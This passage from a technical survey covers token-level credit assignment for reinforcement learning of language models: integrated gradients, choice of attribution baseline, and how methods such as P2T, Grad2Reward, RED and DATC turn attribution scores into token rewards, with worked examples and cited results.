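The text disappears only where $\alpha\lVert x\rVert$ becomes comparable to $\sqrt{c}$. If the embedding is 20 times as long as $\sqrt{c}$, the normalized vector still has 89% of its full length at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 71% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Nearly all of the change from text to no text therefore happens in the first tenth of the path. A sum over $\alpha = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 1$ captures only about half of this change. If the embedding were 1,000 times as long as $\sqrt{c}$, the sum would miss almost all of the change.

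Now consider the gradient. Let $u$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the normalized vector, and let $n = x/\lVert x\rVert$. Where $c$ is negligible, the gradient that passes back through the normalization at $\alpha x$ is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha \lVert x\rVert}\,\big(u - (u^\top n)\,n\big).$$

If $u$ stays about the same, this gradient grows as $1/\alpha$, because a small sideways step near zero changes the direction of the vector a lot. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, the gradient is (0.128, −0.096) at $\alpha = 1$, with a length of 0.16. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is (1.28, −0.96), with a length of 1.6.

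The inner product with the embedding is zero in both cases, because the gradient is perpendicular to $x$. This makes the choice between signed scores and norms important:

- A norm retains the $1/\alpha$ growth. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the three with the smallest $\alpha$ contribute half of the sum.
- A signed score cancels it. Until $c$ matters, the route through the first normalization layer contributes nothing, however much the first attention layer depends on the token.

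The score can still change along the path because each block adds its output to its input, so the embedding also reaches later layers directly. As $\alpha$ falls, this direct contribution shrinks while the output of the first attention layer stays the same, so the path mostly varies their relative size. The derivation is less exact for models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each embedding before normalizing.

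Starting from the padding embedding avoids the problem only if that embedding is long enough. If it is perpendicular to the token's embedding and a tenth as long, the interpolated embedding has already turned halfway towards the token's after 9% of the path. Placing more steps near the start makes the sum more accurate, but it also evaluates more inputs that are unlike anything in training.

### What gradient times embedding adds up to

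The same reasoning explains the total of the scores in Grad2Reward, which uses zero as its baseline. Differentiating the score of the rescaled response at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, s(\alpha E)\,\Big|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_i g_i^\top e_i .$$

The sum of gradient times embedding is therefore the rate at which the score changes when all embeddings are scaled by a common factor. If the sum is 0.2, making every embedding 1% longer raises the score by about 0.002. The sum doesn't show how the score would change if the text were removed. If a network used the embeddings only after normalizing them, the sum would be zero for both excellent and terrible responses.

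Normalization works on each position separately, so the same limitation applies to each token. With a zero baseline, $g_i^\top e_i$ omits token $i$'s contribution through the first normalization layer and captures only its direct route to later layers. The Qwen and Llama judges used by Zhang and colleagues have this design. Their policy still beat GRPO, so the direct route may carry enough information to be useful. A baseline such as the padding embedding in P2T changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so the attribution includes both routes.

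### Tests on language models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, computed integrated gradients along a path from zero in LLaMA-3.2 1B. In their example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the norm of the plain gradient highlights the earlier word "Columbia". Integrated gradients instead gave very high scores to the first few tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

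Plotting the gradients at different values of $\alpha$ showed why. Around $\alpha = 0.01$, they were large enough to dominate the integral, as the $1/\alpha$ growth would predict, and were concentrated on the earliest tokens, falling off roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate values, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Liu and colleagues connect the pattern at small $\alpha$ to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of content.

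They also compared integrated gradients, with 20 steps, with gradient times embedding on six models. The test replaces the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the correct next word falls. A larger fall means a better ranking. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the average falls were:

| Model | Replacing with zeros: single gradient | Replacing with zeros: integrated | Replacing with padding: single gradient | Replacing with padding: integrated |
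|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.12 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Integration made the ranking worse for both LLaMA models and hardly changed it for the Qwen models. For Gemma, the effect depended on what replaced the tokens. Integrated gradients did clearly better only on German–English translation with Gemma-3 4B, where the fall was 1.34 instead of 1.17, but this advantage disappeared when padding replaced the tokens (0.42 and 0.43).

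This is good evidence against using 20 times as much compute to get a norm along a path from zero, but weaker evidence against signed integrated gradients. Both methods in the table use an unsigned length, as GRAIL does, so the $1/\alpha$ part doesn't cancel. The models also predicted words instead of scoring responses.

Other results are more favourable. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language and vision-language models while they run, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) got more plausible scores by fixing the attention weights at their values for the real text. This prevents attention from shifting along the path but leaves out any influence a token has on the weights. The scores were still usually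 too concentrated on the most recent token.

### Has anyone trained a policy this way?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have clearly trained a policy on path-integrated reward model scores. P2T's best result may be an exception, but its estimator remains uncertain. The conference version by Wu and colleagues reports that the result came from integrated gradients. If so, integration improved it by 1.2 points over the single gradient.

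The closest other methods do only part of this. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. train policies with reward gradients, but take them only at the response as written. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) does integrate along a path, from a baseline such as zero to the actual activations inside a language model. It weights the gradient of each generated token's log-probability by its advantage, so that the result reflects whether the final answer was correct. But it uses the scores to find components that matter for reasoning and then amplifies them without updating the model's weights.

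A simple, direct comparison would use one step in the first run and perhaps 50 in the second, keeping the reward model, the attribution baseline and the conversion into token rewards the same. For a group of eight responses, going from one step to 50 would raise the compute needed for attribution from the equivalent of 24 forward passes to 1,200.

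## Choosing the attribution baseline

Every attribution score compares a token with something else, called the attribution baseline. In the Canberra response, "five" scored +0.2 against padding and −1.0 against "half a", with the same reward model and the rest of the response unchanged. Both scores are right, because "five" is better than padding but worse than the correct figure, "half a".

The standard advice for integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is to use a baseline with a near-zero output, so that the attributions explain the whole output for the input. A near-zero probability from a classifier means that the classifier detected no sign of the class. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a near-zero score has no such meaning, and the advice doesn't settle which baseline to use.

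Two other properties matter more for token rewards. The baseline should remove what the token contributes without adding a signal of its own, and the baseline's score should be the same for all responses to a prompt.

### The candidates

| Baseline | What it puts in the token's place | Has the reward model met it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | A filler | Rarely or never inside a response |
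| End-of-response token | A signal that the answer stops here | Yes, but only at the end |
| Mask token | A gap to fill | Only if training included masked text |
| Unknown token | An unreadable word | Depends on the tokenizer |
| Zero vector | Nothing, not even a direction | No |
| Vocabulary mean | A blend of all tokens | No |
| Sampled plausible tokens | Words that could have stood there | Yes |
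| Alternative response | The matching part of another answer | Yes |

The first six baselines remove everything specific to the token except its position, while plausible tokens and alternative responses remove only what distinguishes the token from others that could have taken its place.

**Padding.** Reward models process a lot of padding in training, but it hardly ever affects their computation on real tokens. In a left-to-right model, padding after the response cannot affect earlier positions, as *VoidPadding* (2026) points out for instruction tuning. Padding in the middle of a sentence is therefore unlike the inputs the model learned from. The padding token also differs between models. In Qwen models it marks document boundaries during pre-training, so its embedding is trained. Other models have no padding token, so developers have to pick one. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for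 Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) uses the unknown token for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and reserved tokens for other models. Some pipelines pad with the end-of-sequence token, which turns a "padding" baseline into an end-of-sequence baseline without anyone noticing.

**Mask and unknown tokens.** Enguehard prefers the mask because BERT-like models learn to replace it with any word, while an untrained padding embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but suggests that padding may work poorly because training has changed its embedding. Which explanation applies depends on the model. Most reward models have no mask token, and left-to-right models don't learn to read padding or zero vectors as missing text either, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes. An unknown token is a weak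 substitute if the tokenizer can encode any text as bytes, because the token then never appears in training text.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. This argument is much weaker for models that rescale every embedding to a standard length before the first attention layer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) gives the zero baseline as a possible reason that integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern in one example. Zhang and colleagues chose the zero vector for Grad2Reward "for simplicity".

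**Vocabulary mean.** No token has this embedding, but in a first-order estimate it has a simple interpretation. If $w_b$ is the embedding of token $b$, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $\bar w$ the mean embedding, then

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_b g_i^\top (e_i - w_b) = g_i^\top (e_i - \bar w).$$

The score is the average over every replacement, each with equal weight. Most of these replacements are word fragments, code or foreign words that the policy would never write at that position. DATC instead weights the average by the policy's probabilities, which makes the comparison relevant to the update.

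Sampled plausible tokens keep the text readable when only one position changes. Li and colleagues, who used padding in OAR-P, acknowledge that padding may shift the input further from normal text than a realistic edit would. Integrated gradients, however, needs a baseline for all positions at once. Words sampled separately for each position don't form sentences, but sampling a complete response avoids this problem.

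The baseline can be an alternative response to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict the difference in score between two such complete responses. Suppose the baseline is the Canberra response with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra", and it scores −2.0 instead of 1.0. The attribution scores from integrated gradients then add up to 3.0, which corresponds to a 95% chance that an annotator prefers the original. Tokens that the two responses share get exactly 0, because $e_i - e'_i = 0$, so "Canberra" gets the full 3.0.

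The error "five million" gets no attribution because it appears in both versions. The responses also need the same number of tokens. Replacing "five" with "half a", which is two tokens, shifts every later token by one position, so each is compared with the wrong token. An alternative response therefore works better as a baseline when it is a small edit of the original than when it is written independently.

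### P2T's comparison

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four baselines, keeping the other settings the same. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| Plus step rewards, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| Plus redistribution within steps, padding token | 53.8% |
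| Plus redistribution within steps, vocabulary mean | 52.5% |
| Plus redistribution within steps, zero vector | 51.4% |
| Plus redistribution within steps, end-of-response token | 50.3% |

They attribute the ranking to how neutral each baseline is. The padding token almost never occurs within a response, so it carries little content there. The end token marks a completed response, so it adds a signal instead of removing one. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean carry no such signal, but the reward model never received them as inputs, which may make the first-order estimate less reliable.

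The last part of this explanation is less convincing than the rest. If the results come from the first-order estimate, as the October 2026 revision states, the reward model never processes the baseline at all. The estimate is

$$g_i^\top(e_i - e_\varnothing) = g_i^\top e_i - g_i^\top e_\varnothing,$$

and the gradient $g_i$ comes from the original response. An unfamiliar vector can make the estimate a poor guide to the exact occlusion score, but training didn't use the exact score.

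The explanation for the end token fits the formula better. Only the term $g_i^\top e_\varnothing$ differs between baselines, and for the end token it can be large and vary from position to position. Take the invented gradients and embeddings from the earlier example, with an end token at (−1, 4):

| Baseline | "Canberra" | "five" | Shares by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | 2.0 | −1.0 | 67% and 33% |
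| Padding (0, 0.5) | 1.6 | −0.7 | 70% and 30% |
| End token (−1, 4) | −0.6 | 2.2 | 21% and 79% |

Using the end token as the baseline reverses both signs and moves most of the weight from "Canberra" to "five". Computing exact occlusion scores with each baseline would show how much of P2T's ranking comes from the baselines and how much from errors in the estimate.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that the choice of baseline can matter as much as redistributing rewards at all. The best and worst baselines are 3.5 points apart, while redistribution with padding as the baseline gained 3.2 points over giving every token in a step the same reward. Redistribution with the end token as the baseline gained nothing.

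The smaller gaps are much less certain. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, and each benchmark counts for a seventh of the average. Solving one more AIME problem in all eight attempts raises the average by 0.48 points, so padding's lead of 1.3 points over the vocabulary mean is equivalent to fewer than three such problems. Wu and colleagues report one number per baseline, without the spread over repeated training runs.

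Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether the right tokens got the credit. The ranking might not hold for a general reward model, which may react more strongly to a damaged sentence than a model that checks mathematical steps would.

### How completeness can reward length

When token rewards satisfy completeness, they add up to the score of the response minus the score of the baseline. If the baseline is a row of padding tokens as long as the response, its score may depend on the length. The following numbers are invented:

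| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 50 | 200 |
| Score of the response | 3 | 3 |
| Score of equally long padding | −4 | −7 |
| Sum of the token rewards | 7 | 10 |

The reward model rates the two responses as equally good, but the longer one receives 3 points more in training. To see the effect on the policy, write $b(x,n)$ for the score of $n$ padding tokens under prompt $x$. A policy trained on the sum of its token rewards maximises

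$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,n)\big],$$

where $n$ is the length of response $y$. In the example, $b$ falls by 0.02 per token. Adding 100 tokens of filler that lower the real score by 1 point therefore raises the total reward by 1 point. If $b$ rose with length instead, the policy would learn to write too little.

An offset that depends only on the prompt does no such harm. The policy's response can't change it, so it adds nothing to the expected policy gradient. GRPO also removes the offset when it subtracts the group mean, provided that it compares whole-response totals.

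How strongly a baseline's score depends on length has to be measured for each model. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports a language model's output for inputs made up entirely of mask or padding tokens:

| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Only padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

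At lengths of 25 tokens or more, the output for the mask hardly changes, while the output for padding falls and then rises. This shows that a baseline's output can depend on length, and not always in one direction, though these outputs aren't reward model scores.

A baseline of zero vectors still depends on the length of the response. In the first attention layer of a Llama-style model, the attention score between a zero vector and any other position is 0, which gives a weight of $e^0 = 1$ before the weights are normalized to sum to 1. If the prompt's tokens have a total weight of 50 before normalization, they get half of the attention when the response is replaced by 50 zero vectors and a fifth when it is replaced by 200. The zero input that Zhang and colleagues describe as a constant reference is therefore constant only among responses of the same length.

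This didn't affect their training, because Grad2Reward turns the scores into shares of the reward, and P2T does the same within each step. More generally, rescaling the scores to a fixed total removes the offset.

Occlusion can reward length too, although its scores don't satisfy completeness. Suppose that replacing any ordinary token with padding lowers the score by 0.01 just because the text looks damaged. These amounts add up to 0.5 for a 50-token response and 2.0 for a 200-token response.

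### Earlier and newer tests of baselines

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, treat each baseline as an assumption about what a missing input looks like. They give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so 0 is a strange way to represent missing information. A zero baseline would also give this input no importance for a patient whose blood sugar really was 0. Similarly, a black baseline for images gives no credit to black pixels, even when they make up the object.

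Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data, which avoids dependence on a single colour but takes more samples to converge. In a test on 1,000 images, baselines from the training data and from random noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better in such tests when they resemble the test's method of removing information. They did not name a best baseline.

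In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by inserting artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label, either alone, together with another token or by their order. Classifiers trained with these tokens were almost 100% accurate on texts containing them, while classifiers trained without them performed at chance. A good attribution method should therefore rank the inserted tokens highest.

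The table shows the average share of top places held by planted tokens across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.36 | 0.82 |
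| $L_2$ norm of the gradient, no baseline | 0.98 | 0.61 |

For BERT, the mask matched or beat the zero vector in all nine combinations, and padding was the worst on average. For the LSTM, the zero vector was the best of the three. A ranking of baselines found on one architecture may therefore not hold on another, and this includes P2T's preference for padding. The gradient norm's success with BERT is also less relevant to training than it seems, because the test measures only which tokens matter, not which ones lower the score.

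Bastings and colleagues also tested LIME, which replaces random subsets of words. With BERT, the unknown token usually worked better as the replacement than the mask token. They suspect this is because the fine-tuning data included unknown tokens but no masks. If so, the best baseline also depends on the data used in the model's last stage of training, which for a reward model is the preference data.

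Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that blacking out irrelevant parts of brain scans pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour stayed visible. They call this missingness bias and measure it by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift. They also studied Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with a placeholder. In their experience, the bias depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing. This favours occluding single tokens, which changes 0.2% of a 500-token response, over using a baseline that replaces the whole response.

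One remedy is to fit a linear correction to the model's outputs on damaged inputs. For a reward model, the simplest version would subtract the average effect of replacing a token. If that average is 0.2, the attribution for "five" against a padding baseline falls from +0.2 to 0. The correction preserves the ranking of the tokens, but it also removes whatever the average token really contributes.

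The *Jacobian Scopes* experiments by Liu and colleagues show roughly how much replacing tokens with zeros disrupts current language models. On LAMBADA, zeroing randomly chosen tokens lowered the log-probability of the correct last word by 0.23 to 0.42, depending on the model. In most of the models, this was about a fifth of the drop from zeroing the tokens that gradient times embedding ranked highest. Some of the random tokens were surely informative, so the damage from the zeros themselves is probably smaller than these drops.

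### A procedure

1. **Decide on the comparison.** To change what the policy writes, compare a token with others that the policy could have written there. To find out what the reward model reacts to, use a neutral filler. With a first-order estimate, padding is a reasonable default, given P2T's results.
2. **Look up the actual token.** Check which token the software uses for padding, and reject it if it also ends responses. Compare the length of its embedding with those of ordinary tokens and list its nearest neighbours. An unusually short embedding or a close neighbour with a clear meaning is a warning sign.
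3. **Measure the damage.** In a few hundred responses, replace words that shouldn't matter, such as an optional comma, and score the responses again. The average change should be small compared with the differences in score within a GRPO group. Do this separately for good and bad responses, because a baseline that harms only the good ones distorts the comparison between them.
4. **Measure the effect of length.** Score rows of 10, 50, 200 and 500 baseline tokens under about a hundred prompts. If the score changes with length, don't use unscaled sums as rewards.
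5. **Plant some errors.** Replace a correct fact with a wrong one in responses where the reward model clearly notices the difference. The wrong token should get a lower attribution score than the correct one did. If it doesn't, try exact occlusion with the same baseline, to see whether the baseline or the gradient estimate is at fault.
6. **Try a second baseline.** For a first-order estimate this takes almost no extra compute. Count how many tokens change sign and how many drop out of the top tenth. If many do, train with both baselines and several random seeds before relying on either.

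## Turning attribution scores into training rewards

Attribution scores have no fixed scale. The scores of one response may lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and those of another between −3 and 3, even if the reward model rates both about equally. Before the scores can serve as rewards, a conversion rule has to put them on a common scale and set how negative scores are handled.

### Five conversions of the same scores

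Suppose a response has two tokens with attribution scores of 3 and −2.9, and the response as a whole has a reward of 1.

| Conversion | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3 | −2.9 | 0.1 |
| Scores divided by their sum | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Shares of absolute size | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Softmax shares, temperature 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Weights with mean 1, from the softmax | 1.995 | 0.005 | 2 |

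Using raw attribution scores as rewards preserves their signs, but a response with large gradients changes the policy much more than one with small gradients, regardless of the quality of the responses.

Dividing each score by the sum of all scores makes the rewards add up to 1, but the rewards become very large when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. A small change in one score can also reverse the signs of the rewards. For example, scores of 3 and −2.9 give rewards of 30 and −29, while scores of 3 and −3.1 give rewards of −30 and 31. This conversion is safe only if all scores have the same sign.

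A token's share of the total absolute attribution always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. But the shares don't distinguish a token that raised the reward model's score from one that lowered it.

Softmax shares are also positive, but they preserve the order of the signed scores. They depend heavily on the scale of the scores. In a 500-token response where all other scores are equal, a temperature of 1 gives a token half of the reward if its score is 6.2 above the rest, but only 0.5% if its score is 1 above.

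Softmax shares also need care when the reward is negative, because the token that did the most to raise the score gets the largest share of the penalty. With a reward of −1, token 1 in the table would get −0.997.

Weights with mean 1 multiply the response's advantage instead of dividing its reward among the tokens. The average token then gets the same update as in GRPO, and the attribution scores only determine which tokens get a larger or smaller update.

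### P2T: a step reward plus a share

Wu and colleagues give every token the process reward model's score for its step, $R_s$, and add a bonus:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}.$$

Here $I_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$, $w_i$ is its share of the absolute scores in the step, and $\eta$ is the strength of the redistribution, 0.5 by default.

In a 50-token step with a reward of 0.8, a token with the average share of 2% gets $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.8 = 0.808$. A token with a 20% share, ten times the average, gets 0.88, which is only 9% more. The 50 bonuses add up to 0.4, compared with 40 from the step reward.

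Wu and colleagues keep the step reward in the formula because the attribution scores are noisy. Even if the scores are wrong, every token in this step gets between 0.8 and 1.2. But the bonus depends on the step's length. In a five-token step, the average share is 20%, so an average token gets 0.88.

The rule also assumes that bad steps have negative rewards. If a process reward model returns a probability $p$ between 0 and 1, a faulty step might score 0.1, and the token most responsible for the fault would get a slightly higher reward than its neighbours. Using $2p - 1$ as the step reward avoids this.

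The token reward then joins the GRPO advantage $\hat A$, which comes from the correctness of the final answer:

$$A_i = \hat A + \alpha\, r_i, \qquad \alpha = 1 \text{ by default}.$$

If half of a group's answers are correct, $\hat A$ is +1 for the correct solutions and −1 for the wrong ones. The token with a reward of 0.88 gets a total of 1.88 in a correct solution and −0.12 in a wrong one, so a good step in a wrong solution gets almost no penalty. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, $\hat A$ is 0 and the policy still learns from the step rewards. For an unreliable process reward model, Wu and colleagues suggest a smaller $\alpha$, or one that grows during training.

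They also tried a signed version, which subtracts the bonus when a token lowered the step's score:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, \operatorname{sign}(I_i)\, w_i\, |R_s|.$$

In the example, a token with a 20% share and a negative score would get 0.72 instead of 0.88. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the signed version reached 52.6% average accuracy and the absolute version 53.8%, compared with 50.6% for step rewards without redistribution. These labels follow the October 2026 revision and differ from those in the conference version.

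Wu and colleagues suspect that the signed version did worse because positive and negative bonuses don't balance within a step. Another possible cause is that a first-order estimate can get the sign of a token's effect wrong. The signed version then lowers the reward of a helpful token, while the absolute version at worst gives it a bonus of the wrong size.

Grad2Reward's better results with signed scores don't contradict this, because its comparison was with gradient norms, which P2T doesn't use.

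The strength $\eta$ made little difference, with accuracy of 53.5% at 0.25, 53.8% at 0.5 and 53.2% at 1. Wu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it is a little strange that going from 0 to 0.25 gained 2.9 points when it changes the reward of an average token in the example only from 0.8 to 0.804. Doubling the strength to 0.5 gained only another 0.3 points. Either a slight redistribution is enough, or part of the jump is chance variation between training runs. Repeating the runs at 0 and 0.25 with several seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

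### Grad2Reward: softmax shares and future returns

Zhang and colleagues split the reward with a softmax over the attribution scores. A response usually has to meet several rubric criteria, each with a weight $w_k$, so the reward of token $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ met}} w_k\, \alpha_{k,t}}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)},$$

where $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the token's softmax share for criterion $k$. Suppose the Canberra response meets "names the right capital", with a weight of 6, and fails "gives the right population", with a weight of 4. Its total reward is 0.6. If "Canberra" has half of the softmax share for the first criterion, it gets 0.3. Undesirable criteria have negative weights, so the tokens that led the judge to find one met share a penalty.

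The token rewards don't enter the update directly. Each token first gets its return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k.$$

Zhang and colleagues then subtract the mean return over all tokens of all responses in the group and divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a group has two four-token responses, one with a reward of 1 and shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other with a reward of 0. The mean of the eight returns is 2.3/8 = 0.2875.

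| Token of the good response | Reward | Return | Return minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7125 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6125 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1875 | −0.47 |

Training makes the last token of the better response less likely only because little reward remains after it. The first token gets the largest advantage, although the second token contributed six times as much.

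The effect also appears when the responses have equal rewards. If both had a reward of 1 and the same shares, GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0, while the token-level version would give the four positions advantages of 1.11, 0.85, −0.72 and −1.24.

Like any constant offset, the subtraction doesn't bias the update, but it adds noise because each update uses only a few sampled candidates. Comparing each return with the mean return at the same position in the other responses would remove most of this noise.

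Zhang and colleagues also tried RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response only with the others in its group. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the good response's tokens then get 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so none is suppressed. If the other response is equally good, the last two tokens again get negative values.

### When a reward depends on later tokens

A more serious problem is that a token's reward depends on the tokens after it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later actions can't change a reward the policy has already received. But here the reward model scores the finished response, so a different ending changes the gradient at every earlier token, and therefore that token's reward.

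The policy gradient in its full form multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ by the sum of all rewards, past and future. Leaving out a past reward $r_k$, with $k < t$, is harmless if $r_k$ is already fixed when the policy chooses $y_t$, because the omitted term then averages

$$r_k \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = r_k\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = r_k\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

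where $v$ runs over the candidates for $y_t$. If $r_k$ changes with $y_t$, it can't be moved outside the sum, and the omitted term is part of the true gradient.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on the same condition. Its proof that a token-level gradient is unbiased requires each token's advantage to depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point.

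The Canberra example shows how the bias can favour a worse response. Suppose that after "The capital is Canberra.", the policy is equally likely to end the response, for a reward of 1.0, or to add the wrong population, for a reward of 0.5. Suppose also that each word, full stop and end-of-response marker is one token, and that the softmax shares are equal, as they nearly are when the judge is very confident.

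| Next choice | Reward of the response | Tokens from here on | Return from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the response | 1.0 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| "About five million people live there." | 0.5 | 8 of 13 | 0.31 |

The future return is higher for the wrong sentence, so training makes that sentence more likely. The true gradient for the logit of "About" is $0.25 \times (0.5 - 1.0) = -0.125$, while future returns give $0.25 \times (0.31 - 0.17) = +0.035$. The longer response lowers the total reward, but it also shifts reward from the first sentence to the second. The future return includes the second sentence's gain but not the first sentence's loss.

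Subtracting the same group mean from both returns doesn't change which is higher. A rubric that penalises long answers can work against the bias, and Grad2Reward still outperformed GRPO, so the bias doesn't necessarily dominate in practice. Tracking response length during training would show whether it does.

Adding the past rewards back removes the bias, but it also removes the attribution. If the token rewards add up to the response's reward, every token receives that same total, which is the uniform credit that GRPO started with.

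### Rules that avoid the problem

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, compute token rewards that don't depend on later text. They score every prefix of the response with the reward model and take the difference between successive scores:

$$r_t = s(x, y_{\le t}) - s(x, y_{<t}).$$

Summing these rewards from token $t$ to the end cancels everything except $s(x,y) - s(x,y_{<t})$. The return is therefore the score of the whole response minus the score of the prefix, which was fixed before token $t$. If the prefix "The capital is Canberra." scores 0.9, ending the response gives a return of 0.1 and adding the wrong sentence gives −0.4. These returns differ by 0.5, as do the scores of the two complete responses.

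A reward model learns from complete responses, so it may score unfinished ones poorly. In this formula, those errors add noise to the update without changing its average direction. The noise may still matter, since RED performed much worse than GRPO when Hu and colleagues compared them on general preferences.

RED's defence includes a theorem that moving reward between tokens doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total stays the same. Grad2Reward's shares also meet that condition. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an update moves towards the best policy. In the Canberra table, the totals are correct but the update still goes the wrong way.

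The other methods don't add up future rewards:

| Rule | Token reward depends on later tokens | Adds up future rewards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | No | Yes | No bias from omitted past rewards |
| Grad2Reward | Yes | Yes | Can favour the worse response |
| P2T | Yes, within a step | No | Affects only the bonus |
| DATC, OAR, GRAIL | Yes | No | Keeps the sign of the response's advantage |

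In the Canberra example, ending the response has a positive advantage and adding the wrong sentence has a negative one. Any positive weights preserve these signs, so the update goes in the right direction.

Positive weights can still introduce bias when the same token leads to both good and bad responses. Suppose a token appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1, so its average advantage is 0. If its weight is 0.25 in the good responses and 4 in the bad ones, the weighted average is −1.875, and training suppresses the token even though it is neutral.

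*ARCA* (2026) points out that a reweighted gradient stays on-policy when the weights use only quantities available at sampling time, such as entropy. The entropy at a position is also fixed before the policy picks a token, so the weight cannot favour one candidate over another. Attribution scores from a finished response lack this property, but limiting the weights keeps the resulting bias small.

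### Keeping the average weight at 1

DATC turns its directional credits into weights as follows. It standardises the credits within a response to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by the response's advantage $A$, applies a softmax and multiplies the shares by the number of tokens $N$:

$$w_t = N \cdot \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,\hat d_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad A_t = A\, w_t.$$

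The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and rises until every weight lies between $1/\lambda$ and $\lambda$, with $\lambda = 4$ in the main experiments. Hu and colleagues show that, for a given temperature, these weights give the best trade-off between the predicted gain in reward and the distance from uniform weights.

Multiplying by $A$ before the softmax solves the problem with negative rewards. Suppose half of the tokens have a standardised credit of +1 and the other half −1:

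| Advantage of the response | Weights for credits of +1 and −1 | Token advantages |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.75 and 0.25 | +1.75 and +0.25 |
| +0.5 | 1.46 and 0.54 | +0.73 and +0.27 |
| −1 | 0.25 and 1.75 | −0.25 and −1.75 |

Tokens with high credit get the most reinforcement in a good response, and tokens with low credit get the most suppression in a bad one. A response that scores close to the group average has a small advantage, so its weights stay closer to uniform.

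Hu and colleagues compared three limits on Qwen3-14B. The table gives win rates against reference answers on two sets of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Largest allowed weight | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
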